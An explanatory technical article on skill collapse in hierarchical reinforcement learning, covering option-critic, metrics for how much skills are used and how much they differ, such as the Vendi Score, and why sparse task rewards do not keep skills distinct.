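# Skill collapse in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and why sparse task rewards do not keep skills distinct

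## How a manager and its skills learn together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels. In the common two-level version, a high-level policy, the manager, chooses which of several low-level policies, the skills, controls the agent for the next stretch of time. A household robot might have one skill for walking to a door and another for opening it, with a manager to switch between them.

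Dividing an agent into a manager and skills is of little use unless the skills differ. When both levels learn only from the task's reward, the skills often end up behaving alike, or the manager uses one of them almost exclusively. Researchers call this skill collapse. To explain it, we need to know what each level learns from, which a small navigation task can show.

### Learning without a hierarchy

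The task is Four Rooms, a grid that researchers have used to test hierarchical methods since the 1990s. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes a 13-by-13 layout with 104 free cells, divided into four rooms with doorways between them. The goal is the east doorway. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are single moves up, down, left or right. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other move earns 0. This *task reward* is *sparse* because it is zero on almost every step.

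A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1, usually 0.99 in this task. An agent that enters the goal on its 20th move has a return of $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83, compared with 0.37 if it enters on its 100th. The reward is 1 in both cases, but discounting favours short routes. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) trained a standard two-level agent on a version of the task with random starts and goals. After training, the agent needed about 27 moves on average, for a mean return of 0.79.

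Two kinds of expected return do most of the work in what follows. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy straight away, which makes it the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

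Suppose the agent is just left of the goal and still picks all four moves equally often. Moving right gives a return of 1, and each of the other moves leads to a return of, say, 0.9. Then $V$ is 0.925, so the advantage is +0.075 for moving right and −0.025 for each other move. These advantages depend on the current policy. Once the agent moves right 99% of the time, $V$ is 0.999 and the advantage of moving right is only 0.001, even though its return is still 1.

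Policy-gradient methods use these quantities to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the expected return $J$ changes with the parameters as follows:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q(s,a)$$

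The weight $d(s)$ reflects how often, and how early, the agent visits state $s$. In the states the agent visits, the update shifts probability towards the actions with higher returns. Replacing $Q$ with the advantage subtracts the same number from every action's value in a state. This does not change the expected update, because the probabilities in a state must sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0 and the subtracted number cancels out. Most implementations use the advantage because it reduces the noise in updates estimated from a few samples.

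### Skills, stopping rules and the manager

The usual formal account of skills comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call a skill an "option" and give it three parts: a policy for choosing actions, a stopping rule (their "termination condition") that gives the probability $\beta(s)$ of stopping in each state $s$, and a set of states in which the skill may start. For example, a skill for opening doors has a policy for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. The skill stops once the door is open, and it may start only where there is a door. Many later methods drop the third part and let every skill start anywhere. The manager, or "policy over options", picks a skill, the skill acts until its stopping rule ends it, and the manager picks again.

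Hierarchy can speed up learning and planning, though it cannot improve the best achievable behaviour. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that a single-level policy can already represent that behaviour. An agent that commits to a skill for ten steps explores farther than one that chooses a new action at every step and jitters around its starting point. It can also reuse skills across tasks and plan in longer steps. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the planning benefit in their own version of the four rooms, with eight hand-built skills, two per room, each leading to one of the room's doorways. When they planned with single moves, the region of correctly valued cells grew by one cell per round of computation. With the doorway skills, every cell in the rooms next to the goal had an accurate value after one round, and every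 cell in the grid after two.

That was a favourable case, since the goal was itself a doorway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent could not solve the task by planning with the doorway skills alone. Those skills led only to doorways, so it needed single moves as well. Klissarov and colleagues caution more generally that finding a good set of skills can take more experience than solving the task without any.

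With hand-built skills only the manager has to learn. If skill $\omega$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps, collects discounted reward $r$ and stops in $s'$, the manager's estimate of that skill's value moves towards

$$r + \gamma^{k} \max_{\omega'} Q(s',\omega')$$

The manager uses ordinary value learning but treats each whole skill as a single action. The skills stay fixed here, so they cannot collapse, but they can once they learn too.

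### One reward, two returns

When both levels learn, each needs a return of its own. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, write the two out for an agent that cooks with a partner in the video game Overcooked, and the same formulas fit the navigation task. Let the manager choose its $k$-th skill, $\omega_k$, at step $t_k$, so that this skill runs from $t_k$ until just before $t_{k+1}$. The discounted reward within that segment is

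$$R_k = \sum_{t=t_k}^{t_{k+1}-1} \gamma^{\,t-t_k}\, r_{t+1}$$

The skill's objective is the expected value of its own segment, and the manager's is the expected value of all the segments together, each discounted back to the start of the episode:

$$J_{\text{skill}} = \mathbb{E}\,[R_k], \qquad J_{\text{manager}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^{\,t_k} R_k\Big]$$

Both expressions sum the same task reward. Multiplying out the discounts in the second gives the single-level agent's return $G$, term for term. The first is one part of that sum, with time counted from the start of the skill.

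Take an episode in which the agent reaches the goal on move 20 after running three skills, for 8, 7 and 5 steps. The first two segments are worth 0. The third is worth $0.99^{4}$, about 0.96, to the skill that ran it. The manager discounts this by a further $0.99^{15}$ and arrives at 0.83, the figure from before. Read strictly, the skill's formula gives nothing to the first two skills, though they may have carried the agent most of the way. Practical methods soften this by adding an estimate of what the agent can expect from the state it has reached. Ahmad and colleagues compute one advantage for the skills at every step, with such an estimate in it, and a separate one for the manager each time it chooses. (Their full method also pays the skills an *intrinsic reward*, an extra reward that the learning algorithm computes for itself, on top of the task's.)

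### Option-critic

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, the best-known way to train a manager and its skills together. The user sets the number of skills, and the algorithm learns the manager and each skill's policy and stopping rule from the task reward alone, without subgoals. Its "critic" estimates values, and the policies and stopping rules change more slowly in response to those estimates.

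The critic needs values that keep track of which skill is running. Write $\pi_\omega$ for the policy of skill $\omega$, $\beta_\omega$ for its stopping rule and $\pi_\Omega$ for the manager. The value of running skill $\omega$ from state $s$ is an average over the actions the skill might take:

$$Q_\Omega(s,\omega) = \sum_a Q_U(s,\omega,a)\,\pi_\omega(a \mid s)$$

The value of taking one particular action while that skill runs is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

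$$Q_U(s,\omega,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\, r + \gamma\, U(\omega,s') \,\big]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ averages over the states $s'$ in which the action may land the agent. On arrival there the skill either carries on or stops and returns control to the manager, so the value on arrival mixes the two cases:

$$U(\omega,s') = \big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)\, Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\, V_\Omega(s')$$

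The last symbol, $V_\Omega(s')$, is the expected return when the manager chooses again in $s'$, which is the average of $Q_\Omega(s',\omega)$ over its choices. The arrival value gives credit to the skills that received none in the previous example. A skill that brings the agent to a good doorway and stops there is now credited with the return that the next skill can achieve.

Bacon and colleagues showed that the policy gradient carries over to the skills almost unchanged, with the pair of state and running skill in place of the state alone and $Q_U$ in place of $Q$. For Four Rooms, where each skill can simply keep a table of preference weights $w_\omega(s,a)$ and turn them into probabilities, Liu and Jing give the update as

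$$w_\omega(s,\cdot) \leftarrow w_\omega(s,\cdot) + \alpha\,\big[Q_U(s,\omega,a) - Q_\Omega(s,\omega)\big]\,\big(e_a - \pi_\omega(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $e_a$ is a list with 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. If the bracket is positive, the weight of that action rises and the rest fall. The bracket is the advantage of that action over the same skill's usual behaviour in that state. It doesn't compare the action with what other skills would have done. Option-critic compares skills using a different quantity, $A_\Omega(s,\omega) = Q_\Omega(s,\omega) - V_\Omega(s)$, to adjust the stopping rules.

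### One episode, step by step

An agent has two skills, and every weight and value starts at zero, so each skill picks all four moves equally often and stops with probability 0.5 in every cell. The skills have equal value, so the manager picks skill 1 arbitrarily. Skill 1 moves the agent up, and the reward is 0. The critic's estimate for that move is 0, which equals the reward plus the discounted value of arriving in the next cell, so the estimate doesn't change. The updates to the skill's policy and stopping rule are both multiplied by zero, so the policy and stopping rule stay the same too. A random draw then decides whether skill 1 continues or the manager chooses again. These steps repeat without changing any weight or value for as long as the reward stays 0.

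Eventually the agent reaches the goal by chance. Suppose skill 1 was running and moved right from the neighbouring cell, A. The reward of 1 exceeds the estimate by 1, so with the critic's usual step size of 0.5, the value $Q_U$ of moving right from A under skill 1 rises to 0.5. Since skill 1 moves right from A only a quarter of the time, $Q_\Omega$ for skill 1 in A becomes 0.125. The bracket in the policy update is now 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so skill 1 becomes more likely to move right from A. Skill 2 was not running, so its policy does not change.

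The manager's choices also change, though it has no update rule of its own in this version. It picks the skill with the higher $Q_\Omega$, except when it occasionally picks at random to explore. In cell A, skill 1 now has the higher value.

In a later episode, skill 2 is running as the agent steps into A. Suppose $Q_\Omega$ there has reached 0.2 for skill 1 and is still 0 for skill 2. Skill 2 stops with probability 0.5, and if it does, the manager will nearly always choose skill 1. If we treat that choice as certain, the arrival value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The critic therefore raises its estimate for the move skill 2 just made, and skill 2 becomes more likely to repeat it. In this way, value spreads backwards through the rooms, from cell to cell and from skill to skill, and all of it comes from rewards of 1 at the goal.

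### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Researchers treat the difference between two skills as a difference between probability distributions, and they measure it with three quantities from information theory. The examples below give these quantities in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is: $H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$. If the manager picks each of two skills half the time, the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. If it picks skill 1 nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always picks skill 1, the entropy is 0. The same measure applies to a skill's choice of action. In experiments on Atari video games, Bacon and colleagues found that skill policies quickly became deterministic, and added a penalty for low entropy to slow this down.

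*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where the last term is the average entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. For example, an agent at a junction can go left or right. Skill 1 goes left nine times in ten, skill 2 goes right nine times in ten, and the manager uses them equally. Uncertainty about the direction is 1 bit for an observer who does not know which skill is running and 0.47 bits for one who does, so the mutual information between skill and direction is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if both skills went left with the same probability.

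*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another, $q$: $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. It is zero when the two are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. The divergence of skill 1's 90–10 split at the junction from an even split is 0.53 bits, and in the other direction it is 0.74 bits.

The value 0.53 appears twice because mutual information equals the average divergence of each skill's behaviour from the mixture of the two skills, which here is the even split. Ahmad and colleagues write mutual information in this form, with actions as the behaviour. Comparing each skill with the mixture also keeps the divergence finite. If skill 1 always went left and skill 2 always went right, the divergence between them would be infinite, but each would be exactly 1 bit from the mixture.

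## What skill collapse looks like and how to measure it

Suppose an agent with four skills finishes training on the Four Rooms task, and its hierarchy is useless. Three different things may have gone wrong, and papers often fail to distinguish them. All four skills may have learned the same behaviour. One skill may have learned the whole route to the goal, so the manager almost never runs the other three. Or the manager may use four different skills, each of which stops after a single move.

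Skill collapse means that an agent effectively uses only one behaviour, either because its skills behave alike or because one skill is active nearly all the time. Termination collapse is a separate failure in which skills stop after one step, though they may still behave differently from one another.

### Each failure without the others

Four identical skills have the same value in every state, so a manager that breaks ties at random will use them about equally often. Use can also be uneven when the skills differ. In option-critic with a separate table for each skill, skills that the manager never picks keep their initial random behaviour, which looks nothing like a direct route to the goal. Four skills that each move in a different direction (up, down, left or right) can be distinct and used equally often but stop after every move, which makes the manager a single-level policy with the skills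 as its actions.

One failure can also lead to another. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, a second paper on Overcooked, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) argue that skills converge on similar behaviour when they all maximise the same reward and nothing keeps them distinct. One skill may then run for whole episodes. The stopping rule has little basis for ending it, since switching to another skill would change almost nothing. They use this argument to motivate a new method and do not test whether the failures occur in this sequence.

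Skill collapse does not necessarily lower the return on the training task, since the best behaviour there needs no hierarchy, but it undermines the benefits of having skills. An agent whose skills behave alike cannot adapt by switching between them. For example, one of the Overcooked kitchens is a ring that people may walk in either direction, and an agent with six copies of the clockwise behaviour will keep meeting anticlockwise walkers head-on. Exploration suffers too, because trying another skill takes the agent nowhere new. Skills can also make an agent easier to understand, but only if different skills do different things. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can follow a robot's decisions more easily as a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" than as forces on its joints.

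The main problem with a single dominant skill is that the agent has little to reuse when the task changes. If the goal in Four Rooms moves, a skill for leaving one room by its south doorway is still useful, but a skill for the complete route to the old goal mostly isn't, and the other three skills have had too little practice to help.

Termination collapse stops the agent from committing to a skill, so it can go back to jittering around its starting point. Working out which decisions led to a result also becomes harder, because the agent must trace it back through many single moves instead of a few long decisions.

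### One word for several problems, and several words for one

The terms used in the literature do not match these failures. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes managers that never select "bad" skills, which therefore get no reward signal to improve, and credits Shazeer and colleagues with noting the problem in 2017. It calls a similar feedback loop in an earlier skill-learning method the "Matthew Effect", a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. Both descriptions concern how much skills are used, not how similar they are.

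*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) uses "option degeneration" both for skills that shrink to a single action and for one skill that never stops and takes over the entire task. The term doesn't cover skills that behave alike. A recent textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), uses "option collapse" only for skills that behave almost identically, and lists switching too often and never switching as separate faults.

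The term "skill collapse" is also ambiguous. Ahmad and colleagues, in their paper on action disentanglement, define it as all skills converging to "a dominant behavior", which could easily be read as a claim about which skills get used. The newest term, Liu and Jing's "policy necrosis", describes a different failure within a single skill, where the policy in a given state fixes on the first action that looked good and never updates again. Comparing these papers therefore requires checking what each one measured.

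### Measuring use and duration

The simplest measure is the share of steps that each skill controls. To turn the shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ into one number, researchers take the exponential of their entropy, with natural logarithms:

$$N_{\text{used}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The exponential of the entropy of skill usage is the *effective number* of used skills. If four skills are each used 25% of the time, the effective number is 4. If the shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.168 nats and the effective number is about 1.2, which matches the intuition that the agent has one working skill and rarely uses the others.

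Eysenbach and colleagues tracked this number for agents with 50 skills on simulated control tasks. It stayed at 50 by construction when they picked skills uniformly at random during training, but fell about tenfold when they let training adjust the probabilities. These agents received no task reward, so skill use can become uneven even without one.

The effective number does not depend on what the skills do, so equal use of four identical skills gives 4 even though there is only one behaviour. Johnson and Weitzenfeld illustrate a healthy agent with a route coloured by the skill running at each point. The route has three colours, which rules out a single dominant skill, but the three skills could still all produce the same behaviour.

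A skill can be necessary even if the agent rarely uses it. For example, a household robot may spend 97% of its steps walking and 1% opening doors, and still depend on the door skill. Disabling the rarely used skills and measuring the return again would distinguish this case from collapse.

The effective number of skills also depends on whether one counts steps or choices. Suppose the manager picks each of four skills once, and skill 1 runs for 97 steps while the others run for one step each. The effective number is 4 if one counts choices and 1.2 if one counts steps. Eysenbach and colleagues avoided this problem because each of their skills ran for a whole episode. In option-critic, skills stop at different times, so the two counts can differ greatly.

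The direct test for termination collapse is skill duration, the number of steps from a skill's start to its stop. An average of about one step shows termination collapse, but a longer average can hide skills that stop after one step. For example, if the manager picks four skills equally often, and two last 1 step and two last 19, the average is 10. Bista suggests a histogram of durations. Duration does not show whether skills differ, and it can miss a dominant skill that stops regularly if the manager keeps choosing it again.

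### Measuring difference

To compare skills directly, one can put them in the same state and compare their action probabilities. Their average divergence from the mixture of all the skills, which Ahmad and colleagues use as an intrinsic reward, also works as a measure:

$$D(s) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\Big\|\,\sum_j w_j\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\Big)$$

They set the weights $w_i$ to the manager's probabilities of choosing each skill. For the four skills that each move in their own direction, $D$ is 2 bits, the maximum, if the manager uses them equally. If it uses them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the time, $D$ drops to 0.24 bits, although no skill has changed, because the mixture is now almost the same as skill 1. A low value can mean either similar skills or uneven use. Setting all the weights to one quarter removes this ambiguity.

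Even with equal weights, skills that take different actions may produce the same results. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm grasping a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an observer cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing. Comparing actions can also understate how much skills differ. Suppose that in a long corridor, one skill steps right 55% of the time and left otherwise, while another does the reverse. Their action distributions diverge from the mixture by only 0.007 bits in every cell, yet after 100 steps the skills are on average 20 cells apart.

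A *discriminator*, a network trained to guess from behaviour which skill is active, can pick up such differences if it looks at the states that the agent reaches. In the corridor, someone who saw only the final cell could name the right skill about 84% of the time. But the accuracy figure needs care:

- With equal use of four identical skills, guessing gives 25%. If skill 1 runs 97% of the time, a discriminator that always answers "skill 1" scores 97%, even if the skills are identical. A fair test gives every skill the same number of samples.
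- The network may memorise accidents. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, warns that an expressive discriminator can easily overfit to skills that are still random, so the test needs fresh episodes.
- Accuracy stops at 100%. Four skills that end in neighbouring cells can reach it just as well as four skills that end in different rooms. In their partner-aware paper, Ahmad and colleagues make the same point about the mutual information between skills and states, which cannot exceed the entropy of the skill choice. Once an observer can always name the skill, exploring more widely adds nothing.

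The partner-aware paper also compares whole stretches of behaviour. The network summarises each stretch as a vector, and these vectors are similar within a skill and dissimilar across skills. This is decent evidence that the new method's skills are distinct in the two kitchens shown. But the comparison covers only that method, so it does not show that the rival methods' skills had collapsed.

### The Vendi Score

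The Vendi Score applies the effective-number idea to difference instead of use. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where researchers measure diversity by the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. For $n$ skills, one fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means wholly different. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ are never negative and sum to 1, so they can stand in for the shares:

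$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Four identical skills have one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, for a score of 1. Four wholly different skills have four eigenvalues of 0.25, for a score of 4. Two pairs of identical skills score 2 if the pairs are wholly different from each other. Partial similarity can give a fractional score, such as 2.9 when every pair of the four skills has similarity 0.5. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of items (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026), which is a problem for large datasets but not for a handful of skills.

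The table applies the measures to four skills in the middle of a room. When the skills are distinct, each moves in a different direction, and when they are identical, all four move right. The discriminator predicts the skill as accurately as possible from the moves in the agent's ordinary episodes. The similarity of two skills is 1 if they move in the same direction and 0 otherwise.

| Skills | Effective number used | Divergence, equal weights | Divergence, manager's weights | Discriminator accuracy | Mean duration | Vendi Score |
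|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct, equal use | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% | 10 steps | 4 |
| Identical, equal use | 4 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10 steps | 1 |
| Distinct, one used 97% | 1.2 | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 100% | 10 steps | 4 |
| Identical, one used 97% | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 10 steps | 1 |
| Distinct, equal use, stopping at once | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% | 1 step | 4 |

No single column separates all five cases. A measure of use, a measure of difference with equal weights, and the duration are enough together.

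The Vendi Score does not detect lopsided use here because each skill enters the matrix once. One remedy is to compare stretches of behaviour sampled from the agent's episodes. If 97 of 100 equally long stretches come from skill 1 and one from each of the others, and the skills are completely different, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the score is again 1.2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) relates the eigenvalues to how common each kind of item is, and derives a family of scores that give rare items more or less weight. For these 100 stretches, the scores range from 4, when every skill counts equally however rare it is, to 1.03, when only the most common skill counts.

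### VendiRL and the choice of similarity

Lintunen brought the score to reinforcement learning under the name "effective number of unique skills". In the main demonstration, an agent runs each of its eight skills five times. To compare two skills, Lintunen draws a ball around every point each skill visited, just large enough to reach a chosen near neighbour, and treats all of a skill's balls together as its region. The similarity between the two skills combines the share of each skill's points that fall inside the other's region. Out of a possible 8, untrained skills scored 2.646 and skills trained to be distinguishable scored 7.617.

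The untrained skills scored above 2.5, so a score of 2.6 after training would not show that the agent had found two or three useful behaviours.

Besides overlap, Lintunen tries three other definitions of similarity. One compares the directions of the skills' average positions, seen from the origin. Another converts the distance $d$ between those positions into a similarity, $e^{-d}$. The third compares how large an area each skill covers. Suppose two skills both head east and cover equally large areas, but their average positions are 2 and 10 cells from the origin. They are identical by direction or area, which gives a Vendi Score of 1, but their similarity by distance is $e^{-8}$, practically zero, which gives a score of 2. The distance-based score also depends on the unit of length. Two skills with average positions 10 centimetres apart score 1.2 with $d$ in metres and 2.0 with $d$ in centimetres.

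Lintunen regards this freedom as an advantage because users can choose what kind of difference matters to them. When agents in a simple two-dimensional world received the Vendi Score as their reward, the direction measure produced eight skills that fanned out around the origin, the distance measure produced skills that moved away from one another, and the area measure produced skills that differed in how widely they spread. But the same freedom makes collapse harder to diagnose, because an agent can look collapsed by one definition and fully diverse by another. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same similarity function, the same units and a similar number of skills. Lintunen did not test whether skills that score well help an agent on later tasks.

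## Why the task reward does not ask for distinct skills

An agent with four identical skills can achieve the highest possible return in Four Rooms, so training on the task reward cannot improve its return by making the skills distinct. A short proof shows why the same is true of a broad class of tasks. The proof concerns only which agents have the highest return, not how an agent learns.

### Collapsed skills can be optimal

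The proof covers fully observed *Markov decision processes*, where the agent sees the complete state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the discount factor is below 1, a standard theorem guarantees a policy $\pi^*$ that achieves the highest possible expected return, $V^*(s)$, from every state $s$. No other way of choosing actions can achieve a higher expected return, even if it uses memory.

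1. A manager with its skills is one way of choosing actions. Each action depends on the current state and on which skill is running, and the running skill is just a piece of memory. The agent's return from $s$ therefore cannot exceed $V^*(s)$, whatever its manager, skills and stopping rules.
2. Make every skill a copy of $\pi^*$. Whichever skill the manager picks, and whenever that skill stops, the next action follows $\pi^*$. The return from $s$ is exactly $V^*(s)$.
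3. The agent with identical skills therefore reaches the maximum, and no agent with distinct skills can do better.

The other form of collapse also achieves the optimal return, $V^*(s)$. If skill 1 follows $\pi^*$ and the manager always picks skill 1, the other skills can do anything without affecting the return.

In option-critic, identical optimal skills all have the value $Q_\Omega(s,\omega) = V^*(s)$, so the advantage $A_\Omega(s,\omega)$ is zero in every state and the stopping rules no longer change.

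The proof does not show that the task reward penalizes diversity. In Four Rooms, each skill could follow $\pi^*$ in one room and do something useless in the other three, with the manager switching skills at the doorways. The skills would be very different, and the return would still be $V^*(s)$. Skills can even differ in the same cell without lowering the return. Liu and Jing count 65 cells, out of 103, in which two different moves both lie on a shortest path to the goal. When moves never fail, an agent can break those ties in $2^{65}$ ways, or about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$, and each gives an optimal policy. In the other 38 cells, all the skills that the manager runs there must make the same move.

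The return is therefore the same for collapsed and distinct skills, as long as both lead to optimal behaviour. If all four skills instead collapse onto a policy that gets stuck in a corner, the return is low, and the manager cannot raise it because every choice has the same result. Distinct skills would help this agent, but so would improving the policy that all four skills share.

### When distinct skills do raise the return

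The proof assumes that the task stays the same, that every skill receives all the relevant information, and that a single skill can represent the optimal policy. Distinct skills can raise the return when one of these assumptions fails.

Having many tasks favours distinct skills only when the skills receive less information about the current task than the manager does. Suppose an agent stands at a junction where the goal is on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the other half, and a sign shows which. If the manager observes the sign but the skills observe only the agent's position, two skills that both go left succeed half the time, while one that goes left and one that goes right succeed every time. If the skills also observe the sign, one skill is enough, because the sign is then part of the state and the proof applies again.

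*One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) proposes learning several solutions in one training environment, because a single optimal policy fails if its path is no longer available. Suppose a short route takes 10 moves and a long one takes 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, their returns are 0.91 and 0.90, so taking the long route slightly lowers the return while both are open. If the short route closes after training, an agent that also knows the long one can switch to it, but the training return did not include this benefit.

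The result is different if the short route is closed in some training episodes, say one in ten. An agent that knows only the short route then averages 0.82. Suppose another agent, on reaching the blockage after five moves, switches to a skill that goes back and takes the long route. It arrives on move 22 in those episodes and averages 0.90 overall. Having a second skill now earns more task reward, because the agent encounters the closure during training.

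When an agent can't always see the information it needs, a running skill can serve as memory. For example, an agent might read a sign, walk down a featureless corridor and reach a junction from which it can no longer see the sign. If the manager picks "walk, then turn left" or "walk, then turn right" at the sign, the skill carries the information to the junction, which it couldn't do if the two skills were identical.

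*Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot task of this kind. A small wheeled robot carries objects from two terminals to a base. When the robot empties one terminal, the other refills, but it cannot see from the base whether a terminal is full. Each journey takes almost a hundred motor actions, and at the end the robot has to remember which terminal it came from and whether that terminal was full.

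Ordinary skills are not enough here, even distinct ones. In the paper's simplest counterexample, an agent must alternate between outputting A and B while always seeing the same thing. Without memory, a skill cannot alternate and a manager cannot tell which skill ran last. Steckelmacher and colleagues propose letting the last skill determine which skills may start next. In their solution to the robot task, two skills share one policy for driving from the green terminal to the base. The robot uses one when the terminal is full and the other when it is empty, and only the first allows a return to the green terminal. The robot needs both skills even though they behave identically, so a measure of behavioural difference would wrongly count them as redundant.

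**Varied partners.** Suppose half of the agent's partners in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen walk clockwise and half anticlockwise. If a well-matched pair delivers ten soups and a badly matched pair four, an agent with only clockwise skills averages seven. An agent that recognises the partner's habit and has a skill for each direction can approach ten. This is also a case of hidden information, because the agent cannot tell from a single frame which way a partner usually walks. If all the training partners walk clockwise, an anticlockwise skill adds nothing to the return.

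When each skill is too limited to solve the task alone, the return can strongly favour distinct skills. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2016), in *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)*, give the example of an S-shaped maze in which each policy can only move in one straight line. No single policy can reach the goal, and neither can five copies of the same policy, but five policies can if each covers one stretch of the maze.

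Even so, Mankowitz and colleagues divided the maze into five regions and trained one skill in each, rather than relying on the return to separate the skills. A skill that leaves its region receives the estimated value of the state it enters, so the skill next to the goal learns first, then its neighbour, and so on back to the start. They used regions because, they argue, skills trained on all the data would not specialise. If they are right, joint training can fail to produce distinct skills even when the task requires them.

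### Option-critic's own results

Option-critic learned from the task reward, and two of its best-known results seem to show useful, distinct skills. In the first, Bacon and colleagues trained agents in Four Rooms for 1,000 episodes with the goal in the east doorway, then moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room. An agent's move failed with probability 1/3, sending it to a random neighbouring cell. Option-critic learned the first task at about the same rate as two single-level agents but, averaged over 350 runs, recovered faster after the goal moved.

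This fits the argument, because the advantage appeared when the goal changed, which is one of the conditions under which distinct skills can help. The result is weaker evidence that distinct skills caused the recovery. Bacon and colleagues showed that skills tended to stop near doorways, but did not measure how much the skills' actions differed or rerun the test with identical skills. An option-critic agent also has several separate policies to fall back on, which could help even if none of them is a meaningful skill. Liu and Jing later found that one skill can solve the original task once it explores enough.

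In the second result, from the Atari submarine game Seaquest, option-critic learned two skills, one whose action sequences included the "up" button and one whose sequences included "down". In a pinball game, the agent also divided the work among its skills, using all four in successful runs and repeatedly choosing the same one near the target.

These results are what one would expect if the return does not depend on whether skills differ, since training may then end with either distinct or collapsed skills. They would be hard to explain if the task reward always drove skills together. In the Atari games, however, Bacon and colleagues added a small term that made skills last longer, as well as the penalty for low entropy. Neither rewards skills for differing from each other, but the agents were not trained on the task reward alone. The published evidence for the up/down split is also a short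 stretch of play from one game, so it shows that skills can specialise but gives little indication of how often they do.

Researchers disagree about whether option-critic's skills helped on the original tasks. Bacon and colleagues reported that option-critic scored higher than DQN, a single-level method, in three of four Atari games. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, conclude that the skills mainly helped with transfer to new tasks and did not clearly improve on a single-level policy in the original task.

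### Where the gains from hierarchy come from

The proof compares optimal agents. Real agents are often far from optimal, and distinct skills may help them improve even if the best final policy needs only one skill. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested where such help comes from, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while single-level agents made almost no progress.

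To separate the effects of exploration and learning, Nachum and colleagues trained a single-level "shadow" agent on 70% its own experience and 30% experience from a hierarchical agent. When its updates added up rewards over several steps, the shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. It should have remained far behind if hierarchy mainly made learning easier, so most of what it had been missing was good experience.

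In another experiment, Nachum and colleagues removed the manager and trained five single-level agents on the task reward. At regular intervals, one of the five was chosen at random to act next. This matched the hierarchical agent on all but one task. Switching between identical agents would have changed nothing, so the differences between the five must have helped with exploration. The agents were not rewarded for being different, but they had separate networks, and performance fell when the researchers merged these into one.

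So differences between policies can help during training even though one policy would be enough at the end. Nachum and colleagues studied only hierarchies whose skills run for a fixed number of steps, and they did not test transfer, where the case for distinct skills is strongest.

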